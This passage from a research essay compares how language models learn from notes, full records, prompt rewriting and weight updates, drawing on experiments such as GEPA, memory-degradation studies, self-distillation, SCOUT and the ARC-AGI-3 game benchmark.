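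They split the book accordingly and gave the parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Google's model. The explanations made up over 80 percent of the text. The scores are in chrF++, which also accounts for word order, so they can't be compared with Tanzer's.

| Material in the context | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
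| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Adding the explanations to the examples did not improve translation into English. It raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but the examples alone scored almost as well when Aycock and colleagues laid them out more neatly, with a word-by-word analysis of each. Across all their experiments, the score depended on how many of the words in the test also appeared in the context, and the explanations gave no significant benefit beyond that. The setup in the last row of the table used only about 800 words of context, chosen for each sentence, and scored higher for translation into Kalamang than the setup with the whole book. Results for Nepali and Guarani were similar. A small translation program that the researchers fine-tuned on the examples did about as well as Gemini with the book.

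The model could use grammar on a different task, telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. It did best when given the examples together with a systematic list of grammatical features, such as word order. It did worse with the whole book than with the examples alone.

Gemini resembles Ryle's weak chess player, who can recite every maxim but not apply them. But the examples it learned from are words too, so the experiment shows that this model with fixed weights made better use of some words than of others, not that words leave something out. That bears on Byrnes's claim about textbooks. It is weaker evidence that the model differs from people, because nobody gave a person only the examples or only the explanations. Many human learners also get more from worked examples than from a reference grammar, and the Kalamang book was written for linguists.

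It is unclear how far the result applies to current models, since Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model even in 2024. In April 2025 Meta reported that its Llama 4 Maverick model, with the whole book in its context, scored 50.8 translating into Kalamang and 46.7 into English on the original measure, both below Tanzer's scores. With only half the book, the model scored higher into Kalamang, at 54.0, which suggests that it too had trouble using the additional text. More recent papers, including *Cartridges* (2025) and *SIEVE* (2026), use the benchmark to test ways of storing a text's contents outside the context. To learn whether the late-2026 models use a grammar book more as a linguist would, someone would have to repeat the test that separated explanations from examples on one of them.

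### A child's words and a model's tokens

Critics of language models often compare the amount of text they need with what a child hears. The post *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates a deliberately high limit for a child's first four years:

100 words × 60 minutes × 12 hours × 365 days × 4 years ≈ 105 million words

Researchers generally take 100 million words as about the most a child hears by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as much. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng writes that people generalize to far more tasks than the best models despite having seen much less text.

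The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests what a model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. The organizers reported that the first winner did about as well on grammar tests as Llama 2, which had trained on two trillion tokens, but did worse on tests that required broader understanding. A model that learns from text therefore doesn't need trillions of words to learn English grammar. But the winner had gone through its 100 million words hundreds of times, which no child does, and in 2025 the organizers limited entrants to ten passes. Many entrants also presented simple language first, as parents do, but this mostly didn't help.

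These results make the factor of 100,000 seem less damning, because much of a large model's training text covers law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, and a 13-year-old knows little of that. But a gap remains, because a 13-year-old who has heard 100 million words understands a great deal that the BabyLM models don't.

One common explanation for the gap is that children inherit knowledge from evolution. *AI Learning Efficiency* replies that the human genome holds only about 700 megabytes, while a language model with 8 billion weights, small by current standards, takes up about 12 gigabytes. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body, and it cannot contain any particular language. This is a good argument against children being born with the equivalent of a trained network, but a much weaker one against the idea that evolution produced a better way to learn, because a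 learning procedure can be short. The program that trains a language model takes up far less space than the weights it produces. On this view, children really do learn better than models, and engineers have yet to find the procedure that lets them.

The other explanation is that children take in far more than words. LeCun has estimated how much data reaches a four-year-old's brain through the eyes:

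16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

By LeCun's figures, this is about 50 times the amount of text used to train a large language model. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* objects that most of this stream is redundant. It also argues that if the quantity of sensory data were decisive, blind or deaf people would be much less intelligent, yet their reasoning ability is often normal. Bedny's participants support this argument, because they understood how colour works despite having received almost none of LeCun's 10¹⁵ bytes. Their success shows that the amount of data from the eyes is a poor explanation for people's ability to learn. It does not show that the senses are unimportant, since the participants could still hear, touch and act on things.

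Attempts to give models a child's visual experience have not closed the gap either. Entrants in the 2024 BabyLM competition could train on images as well as text, but none that did so beat the organizers' baseline models. Part of the difficulty may be that people seldom talk about exactly what a child is looking at. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) finds that speech in everyday first-person video matches what is on screen only weakly, compared with the captioned pictures developers normally use. Children must be getting something from such scenes that current training methods do not extract.

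All these figures concern how a learner acquires its first language and general knowledge, which a deployed model has already done. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* treats it as a puzzle that networks need so much training data, yet in many narrow comparisons learn about as well as people from small amounts. In the Kalamang experiments, for example, a few hundred words of well-chosen sentences more than tripled Gemini's score for translating into a language it had never seen. Learning a new job is closer to this learning from small amounts. An agent deciding insurance claims for delivery drones already knows English and insurance, so the trillions of tokens in its training are a poor guide to how many corrections it will need.

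## Experiments comparing notes, full records and changes to the weights

How much an insurer's agent gains from a corrected claim also depends on what happens to the correction. The harness can keep the full record of the case, the model can turn the correction into a written rule, or the developer can use it to change the weights. Researchers have compared these options by giving models similar experience and varying how they keep it. Many of the models are small, partly because outsiders cannot retrain the largest ones, so the results may understate what the best models can do with notes.

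### Rewriting the prompt

Reinforcement learning usually reduces each attempt to one number. If a program fails to compile, the reward is zero, and the error message that explains the failure goes unused. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that uses such messages and leaves the weights unchanged. A model attempts a few tasks, and a model then reads the full record of the attempts, including the reasoning, the scores and any error messages, and uses it to rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that come with every task. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same few tasks and, if the score improves, tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. It picks the next prompt to revise from those that hold the best score on at least one task, so the search can return to another good idea if it gets stuck on one.

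One test involved questions that need several documents to answer. The original prompt contained only an instruction to produce a search query from the question and a summary of the first document. GEPA produced a much longer prompt, with instructions to search for whatever the first document had left out. If the question was about the population of a whole region and the document covered one small parish, the query should name the region. The score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, rose from 42 to 62. Reinforcement learning with 24,000 attempts raised it only to 43.

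Qwen's average score on six tests rose from 45.2 to 54.9 with GEPA and to 48.9 with reinforcement learning. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per test, most of them to check new prompts. The prompts it wrote for Qwen also raised the average score of a different model, GPT-4.1 Mini, by nine points, so the lessons were mostly about the tasks rather than Qwen.

Reinforcement learning scored higher on one test, a mathematics competition, by 38 to 32. That may be because a sentence can tell a model which document to look for next, while it is hard to think of one that would improve its competition mathematics. The competition had only 30 problems, so the difference could also be luck.

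### Corrections at a simulated bank

GEPA improves a prompt on practice tasks, whereas *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) studied an agent that learns from its work. The agent serves customers of a simulated bank. Another model plays the customers, and the agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. An attempt succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. The agent went through 97 tasks four times, with a new conversation each time.

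After each conversation, the agent wrote a lesson in its notes, which it could search later. In one version of the experiment, it was told only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Each lesson had to state a situation and what to do in it, with exact values where they mattered. These are the results for Mistral Large, an open model:

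| Feedback | Successful attempts | Solved at least once, out of 84 tasks the agent without notes never solved |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no notes | 6.4% | 0 |
| Success or failure | 10.3% | 5 |
| Correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 22 |

Corrections raised the success rate to 2.6 times that of an agent that could already search all the bank's documents. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, they raised it from 24.8 to 39.7 percent. Mistral succeeded in 28.9 percent of attempts with Sonnet's notes, a higher rate than with its own.

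Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each version only once. The more important limitation is that they repeated the same tasks in later rounds. The simulated customer might word a request differently the second time, so the agent had to recognize the situation, but it did not have to apply the lesson to a new one. The first round tests that better because every task was new. By late in that round, the notes held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the agent with corrections succeeded in only 9 of its 97 first attempts, compared with 6 for the agent without notes, a difference that chance could explain. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the tasks have too little in common for lessons to carry over. Their experiment is good evidence that notes can preserve a correction, although after succeeding at a task, the agent with corrections succeeded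 at it again in the next round only 65 percent of the time.

### Notes that get worse with rewriting

The bank agent had strict instructions not to weaken a rule it had verified, but in many memory systems the model can rewrite its notes as it works, merging old lessons with new ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this can ruin the notes. They took 19 ARC puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes and had it update a set of notes after each puzzle, with the correct solutions always available. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only about 53 percent of the puzzles when it used the notes. When it wrote notes on all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

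Some decline is likely by chance when researchers select puzzles that a model has already solved, but chance doesn't explain why only one way of updating the notes caused it. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles. The average score fell from 58.5 percent without notes to 38.5 percent after ten rounds of updates. GPT-5.4 had solved each puzzle at least once in ten tries without notes, but it failed 13 of them every time with the notes.

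The damage can occur when the model combines experiences that don't belong together or drops the conditions under which a lesson applies. In a simulated household, for example, some tasks require the agent to put an object somewhere, and others require it to clean the object first. Lessons from one kind of task became too general and misled the agent on the other. If the tasks are all very similar, the notes may describe their surface details and fail on slight variations. Each rewrite also starts from the previous notes, so small mistakes accumulate. A single bad entry can also cause failures. In a simulated web shop, one written procedure kept the agent clicking through to the next page instead of buying anything, and deleting it raised the success rate.

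To find out which step does the most damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do to its notes and compared the scores after 400 updates.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the notes freely | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
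| Use the full records, with no notes | 76.6% |

Full records beat freely rewritten notes by 33.4 points. Having the model write each note without seeing or changing the earlier ones recovered 26.8 of those points. The other 6.6 are roughly what it lost by turning a record into a note. Most of the loss in this experiment therefore came from how the system maintained its notes, which engineers can change.

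Full records worked better than notes in some tests but not all. In the simulated household, they raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 54 to 90 percent, while the note-writing methods reached between 58 and 85 percent. In a test with simulated phone and web apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with one of the note-writing methods. Zhang and colleagues also accept that an agent cannot keep every record in full forever. They recommend keeping the originals as long as possible and rewriting them only when there is a reason to.

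Stronger models had the same trouble when they managed their own notes. GPT-5.5 went from 78 percent without notes to a peak of 80, then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 and then fell to 48, still above its score without notes.

GEPA probably avoids much of this damage because it tests every new prompt before adopting it, but the prompts it adopts can still contain narrow lessons. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA's prompt for a coding agent grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195 over two phases of training. Much of the added text was file paths, error messages and fixes for particular tasks, which are useful if the same task returns but mostly clutter otherwise.

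### Useful lessons in the wrong place

A lesson can pass its test and still make the agent worse at other tasks. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair nine kinds of faulty program. After each batch, a model proposed a new instruction of up to 360 characters. The harness adopted the instruction only if it improved repairs on other programs of the same kind and did not make the agent worse at kinds it had already seen.

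The agent's first batch concerned boundary conditions, such as whether a range includes its last number. The instruction it adopted raised the score for this kind of program by 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the agent used the same instruction for everything, its scores on four other kinds of program fell by 0.117 to 0.461. The test did not detect this because the agent had not yet encountered those kinds.

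The agent averaged 0.775 without any new instruction, 0.713 with the instruction in every prompt, and 0.816 with it only in the prompts for boundary problems. Cheng and colleagues calculated the last figure from saved repairs, so the last two conditions used the same instruction and differed only in which prompts included it.

The harness could restrict the lesson in this way because each program was labelled with its kind, but office work rarely comes with such labels. In 27 further runs, with the kinds in varying orders, the agent averaged 0.848 with labels and 0.810 when a trained program had to guess the kind. An agent that learned nothing averaged 0.793. Without labels, an agent has trouble telling which lesson applies, just as Ryle's weak chess player could not tell which maxim applied.

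Two results give reason for caution about the gains. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, was better at the repairs to begin with and scored about 0.91 however it used its notes. The first model never improved on an instruction it had already adopted. It adopted 63 instructions, each the first for its kind of program in that run, and none of its 17 attempts to replace one passed the test.

### The same facts in the context and in the weights

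People who want models to update their weights often expect a model to use a lesson more flexibly when it is stored in the weights than when it is kept in a file. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing what Gemini 1.5 Flash could infer from a set of invented facts when they were in its context and when it had been fine-tuned on them.

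Some of the facts were about fictional celebrities and always gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*." The test gave the description and asked which of four people it belonged to. The model was nearly always right when the facts were in its context, but nearly always wrong after fine-tuning on them. Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

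The reason lies in what the training measures. Fine-tuning on the sentence reduces

−log p(director of *A Journey Through Time* | Daphne Barrington)

so the film becomes more probable after the name. The test depends on a different quantity,

−log p(Daphne Barrington | director of *A Journey Through Time*)

and nothing in the training directly reduces it. The training data also included other celebrities whose descriptions sometimes came before their names. The model had learned to follow a description with one of those names, so it chose them even when they were wrong. When the sentence is in the context, the model can look back at both the name and the film, and their order matters much less.

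The advantage of context was smaller in other tests. With nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model was less reliable at concluding that glon are less dangerous than femp. Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals when the facts were part of a hierarchy of 110 made-up categories, probably because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. The model had difficulty with both methods when it had learned only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest.

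Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the facts in its context and write out reversals and other consequences, then added this text to the training data. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the one with the facts in its context, and sometimes better. So fine-tuning could store the facts in a form the model could use flexibly, but only after a model had written out their consequences.

### Changing the weights with less forgetting

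Self-distillation makes even more direct use of what a model can do with its context. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, have one model act as both student and teacher:

1. The student receives a task x and writes an answer y.
2. The teacher, which is the same model, receives the task along with an expert's example c. It assigns probabilities to the tokens of the student's answer.
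3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The process repeats with other tasks, while the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

In its basic form, the training reduces

E[log p(y | x) − log p(y | x, c)]

where E is the average over answers the student writes. The quantity is zero when the student answers as if it could see the example. By then the lesson is in the weights, and the model no longer needs the example in its context.

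Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model copy the expert's words, which may be very unlike its own. In self-distillation, the model trains on its own answers, which tends to cause less forgetting, as it does in reinforcement learning. In one test, a model with 7 billion weights chose the right software tool for a request 42 percent of the time alone and 100 percent of the time with an expert's example for the same request. The model is therefore a good teacher when it has the example, though the example did contain the answer. The researchers then trained a model on three skills in turn: using tools, answering science questions and clinical reasoning. The model kept each skill while learning the next with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on each skill dropped once training moved on.

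Self-distillation also has a limit that matters for Byrnes's argument, which is that in any one round the weights can learn only what the model can already do with an example in its context. If the model can't make sense of a textbook in its context, the student can't learn the material from the teacher. The teacher improves along with the student, so many rounds might get past this limit, but training on three fairly familiar skills doesn't test that.

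Another way to reduce forgetting is to limit which weights can change. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer's main component with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. When the model trains on a new fact, each slot gets a score:

share of reads that go to the slot × log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. If they all use it, the logarithm is log 1, or zero, and training does not change the slot, because the model evidently relies on it for general purposes. Training changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

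Lin and colleagues taught a model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and tested it on unrelated questions. Its score on these fell by 89 percent after full fine-tuning, 71 percent with LoRA and 11 percent with the sparse method, which learned at least as many new facts as the other two. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds this kind of memory to already pretrained models and also reports little forgetting. These results are mostly about facts, and a method that stores facts in separate slots may not work as well for a skill that draws on the whole network.

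*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) aims to avoid slow training on each new text. It trains a second network in advance to turn a document into a small set of additional weights, so the model can answer questions about the document without having it in context.

Test-time training changes a model's weights while it is in use, often by training it on the input it has just received. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), many of these methods restore the original weights after each input. This prevents the model from forgetting what it learned earlier, but it also means the weights retain nothing from the new input. Other methods keep the changes, so they risk the same forgetting as other training.

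### Eight methods on one model

Each of these methods looks good in the experiment its developers designed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on the same model, Qwen3 8B. In one experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. With GEPA, the model improved quickly at finance but lost almost all of that gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that left the model at or above its starting score on all three tasks.

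In the other experiments, the task stayed the same while the world changed. In one, the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia from month to month and retain those that had not. In another, it read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days.

| Method | Changed facts | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
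| Prompt rewriting (GEPA) | Largest gains on new facts, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Got worse at predicting later years |
| Self-distillation | Struggled with new facts, and the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 | Reached about 62% on later years |
| Compression (Cartridges) | Little change | Steady at 55 to 58% |
| Online reinforcement learning | Gained 1.6 points on average, with no matching loss on unchanged facts | Got worse on both earlier and later years |

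Reinforcement learning worked well when a reward reliably showed whether an answer was right, but badly with share prices, where a sound prediction often turns out wrong. GEPA could write a new fact into its prompt, but for share prices it wrote general advice about financial analysis that did not help. Compression meant the context took less compute to use, but it did not teach the model much.

The poor result for self-distillation on changed facts may be partly due to how the comparison set it up. In Shenfeld and colleagues' method, the teacher is given an example of the right answer. In the comparison, the teacher was the model from the previous stage, whose information was out of date. A student that has to stay close to such a teacher will be slow to learn the changed facts. The comparison also used a single small model without written reasoning, and the methods might rank differently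 on larger models.

In a final experiment, agents had to complete chains of steps in a simulated Gmail account, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Notes raised one model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. Fine-tuning a smaller model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success on these chains from zero to 40 percent. Both methods helped at every chain length, but success still fell steeply as the chains grew longer. The fine-tuned model completed 6.7 percent of the ten-step chains.

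### Leaving trial and error to small networks

All these methods require useful experience that has already been collected. A system facing a new game has to collect its own. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that large language models require too much computation for this. To try one move, a model has to compute with billions of weights for every token it writes, even if the game allows only four moves.

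Their method, SCOUT, uses networks with about 10,000 weights, which run on an ordinary processor, to explore. A small network plays a game many times and learns by reinforcement learning. Software then converts records of its games into text, and the researchers fine-tune a language model on that text. Finally, the language model plays the game itself and improves through reinforcement learning. The games included Sudoku on a four-by-four grid, a two-by-two Rubik's Cube and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes to their targets.

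A language model with 3 billion weights averaged 0.18 across the games before training, where 1 is a perfect score. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 0.38. With SCOUT, the model reached 0.73 after training on the small networks' games and 0.86 after then playing the games itself. On the hardest version of the cube, SCOUT used 9.6 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with 24 for reinforcement learning alone.

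The language model could surpass the small network it learned from. In one test, the researchers stopped the small network's training early, when it could solve only 55 percent of the Sudoku puzzles. The language model that learned from it went on to solve 98 percent, while reinforcement learning without the small network's examples reached 6 percent. Even poor examples were enough for the model to start learning from its own attempts.

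Wang and colleagues also trained the model on five games in turn and found little forgetting, with a final average of 0.91. But the model had already studied records of all five games, whereas a deployed system would meet them one at a time. SCOUT also needs a simulator where failure is harmless, such as a game of Sokoban that a small network can lose thousands of times. An insurer couldn't let a network decide thousands of real claims wrongly.

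### How the results bear on the three claims

The claim that notes lose information has the most direct support. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the full records instead of the notes, much of the problem went away. Cheng and colleagues found a different fault, which keeping more of the record would not have fixed. Their agent's notes were intact, and the harm came from using them on the wrong tasks.

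Hardly any of these experiments test whether practice teaches things that words leave out, because the experience was already text or easy to write down. SCOUT comes closest, because its small networks gained a skill purely by practice and another model then learned much of it from text. But the text was move-by-move records of whole games, which are very different from a page of advice, and learning from them required changing the other model's weights.

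These experiments leave open whether a model can build new understanding while its weights stay fixed. Lampinen and colleagues' results count against the idea that a lesson is always more flexible in the weights, but they do not test Byrnes's harder case, because the facts were invented and the relations between them were familiar. In the SCOUT experiments, the small language model had the rules of Sudoku in its prompt and solved nothing until training changed its weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97 percent of the same puzzles with its weights fixed, so the small model's failure reflects its weakness more than a general limit. The cube results are better evidence for Byrnes, since Gemini solved 16 percent of the hardest version and the small model trained with SCOUT solved 90 percent. Wang and colleagues did not try putting the small networks' games into Gemini's context, so it remains unclear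 whether Gemini lacked the experience or could not have learned from it without changing its weights.

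## Tests in unfamiliar games

Several tests put a system into a game it has never seen and compare how much experience it needs with how much people need. The model's weights stay fixed while it plays. This comparison matters because a small network can lose Sokoban thousands of times before it plays well, but a new employee gets far fewer chances to learn.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released the best-known of these tests in March 2026. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts by pressing one of a few keys or, in some games, clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, and nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in which the player carries a symbol and must make it match a target before an energy supply runs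 out. Touching a certain marker rotates the symbol, and each refuelling station works only once. The player can learn these rules only by trying things.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random key presses sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Like Chollet's original puzzles, the games require only knowledge from early childhood, such as that objects persist and things fall. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games and tests commercial models on 55 others, which it calls the semi-private set. It uses the remaining 55 for its prize competition.

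Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. So when ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, it means people as a group. OpenAI later estimated from the testers' play records that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

The score compares numbers of actions. For each level, the human baseline h is the number of actions used by the median person among those who finished the level. If the system finishes it in a actions, its score for the level is

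S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. A system that takes 100 scores (10/100)², or 1 percent. One that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 10 scores 100 percent. A faster system gets some extra credit, up to 132 percent by the formula, although the paper's text puts the limit at 115. Later levels count for more, so in a game with n levels, of which the system finishes the first k, it scores

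min(1 + 2 + … + k, 1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

A system that plays at human pace but fails the last of five levels gets 10/15, or about 67 percent. The overall score is the average over all games.

Only moves count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one. ARC Prize stops a system that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect negligible, because the system would earn at most (1/5)², or 4 percent, on that level. But the levels come in order, so a slow learner stopped on level two cannot apply what it has just learned to level three.

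### From half a percent to a hundred

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next releases, 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent.

That score puzzled OpenAI, since the same model had solved an open problem in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed much of the low score to the harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves as well. OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that compacts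 old material instead of discarding it. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The model also wrote only a sixth as many tokens, partly because it no longer had to work out the game afresh on every turn.

ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked such features.

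The format of the games may explain some of the early failures too. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday and colleagues (2026) rewrote five of the public games to show short strings of text instead of grids. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored only 0.4 percent on the semi-private games. The text versions were not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are spatial.

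By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score with the adapter in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 100 percent for GPT-6.2.

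| Model | Released in 2026 | Only notes kept | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list omits the harness used for Fable's 97.7 percent score, but the score is too high to have come from the Standard harness.

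Scores rose from 0.5 to 100 percent in eight months, and developers may have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize thinks this happened with its earlier puzzles, by accident or on purpose. For instance, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour code correctly in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. The semi-private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but does not rule it out. Such training is less likely to explain the difference between results with the two harnesses, because each model is compared with itself.

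### The same weights with and without their reasoning

ARC Prize's two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra come close to a controlled experiment on notes. The games and the weights were the same, and only what the harness carried from one move to the next was different. The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different settings for how long the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting for which ARC Prize gives both scores:

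| Reasoning effort | Only notes kept | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal when the model had only its notes and made almost no difference otherwise. In the notes-only runs, the model probably spent much of the extra effort recovering things it had already worked out. Those runs also cost more ($26,098 compared with $17,332 at maximum effort) because the model needed more moves.

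Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize does not say which harness produced this figure, but it must come from the runs with preserved reasoning, since a system that did so well on nearly every level could not score only 62.7 percent. Astra was expensive, however. Its best run cost about $340 per game, while people finish most of the games within a few minutes.

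The gap is strong evidence that notes lose information. A model that writes a note after a move has to guess what it will need later, and it may leave out the explanations it has ruled out or the reason for its plan. But the gap is not evidence against fixed weights, because Astra's weights were fixed in both conditions. It does not reveal a limit of language either, because OpenAI says its settings preserve the model's own reasoning messages and, after compaction, a summary of them. ARC Prize, however, calls the preserved state opaque, meaning outsiders cannot read it, so it could conceivably hold something other than ordinary text.

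It is less certain how much of the gap is due to bad notes. If the Standard harness in September still dropped the oldest moves, as it did in July, some of the loss came from the missing record. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so Astra may have had little practice writing notes that can be used without it. The later results suggest that models can get better at writing such notes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points more than its predecessor with notes alone, and Fable 5.2 lost only about 16 points without its reasoning, whereas Astra had lost 37.

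Preserving everything also works best on short jobs. The reasoning behind six months of video editing would go through compaction hundreds of times, and these games don't show how much of it would survive.

### Writing the rules as a program

Notes can also be more useful if they take a stricter form. In Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, the model writes its theory of the game as a computer program P:

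(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ is the model's observation at step t, aₜ is its action, and zₜ is whatever the program has stored about the game so far. The output ôₜ₊₁ is a prediction of the next observation. The harness runs the program on every move made so far and reports where the predictions were wrong, and the model revises the program. The model can then search for a winning sequence inside the program, which uses no actions in the real game. The harness carries out that sequence, comparing each result with the prediction, and stops at the first mismatch.

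With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2 percent on the 25 public games. The same model scored 58.7 percent in Claude Code, where it could already keep notes and run programs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.4 percent in Claude Code and 86.1 percent with Schema. The developers measured these scores themselves, on the public set only. The 99.2 percent comes from one model, whereas for an earlier announcement, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, they used a second model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better score.

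ARC Prize does not accept public-set scores as a measure of progress, because the public games are easier and anyone who builds a harness can look at them first. To make the point, it released a harness that scores 100 percent by replaying human moves. It also found that one specially built harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Schema seems less narrow than that harness. Zeng and colleagues also tried Schema with GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games of DiG-bench, where the player must discover hidden rules from short strings of text. At medium reasoning effort, Astra won 19 games with Schema and 11 without it. At maximum effort, it won all 21 with Schema and 19 without it.

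To see which parts mattered, the developers removed them one at a time and had Opus 4.8 play the ten public games that took people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Theory written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| No check while carrying out a plan | 52.4% |

In one level, the player has to fit pieces together by their connectors while one of them grows. The agent with prose notes kept reconsidering how the connectors worked and took 1,219 actions. The agent with a program listed the possible arrangements and took 279. In the game with the refuelling stations, an agent without the check during play assumed it could reuse them. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

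Programs are also text, so this comparison is between two ways of writing. Prose scored 14 points lower because a computer can't test it. An agent may keep a false sentence in its notes for a long time, whereas a false line in a program produces a wrong prediction as soon as the relevant move comes up. This fits the experiments on rewriting notes, in which lessons became less faithful to the records they were based on. Stronger models may need less help. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for the rules of a game and used it to plan. Another approach is to keep the raw record. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for papers in ARC Prize's 2026 competition with a system that stores everything the model saw and did, and lets it search that history with code.

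### What short games leave out

The games are good evidence that a system with fixed weights can learn something unfamiliar with as little trial and error as people need. They are weaker evidence that it could learn a job, because the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, the player sees each success immediately, and most games are over in minutes. None of these conditions holds when learning a podcast producer's taste. Nobody could write a program that predicts that taste exactly, and the effect of a bad cut may not appear in the audience figures until weeks later.

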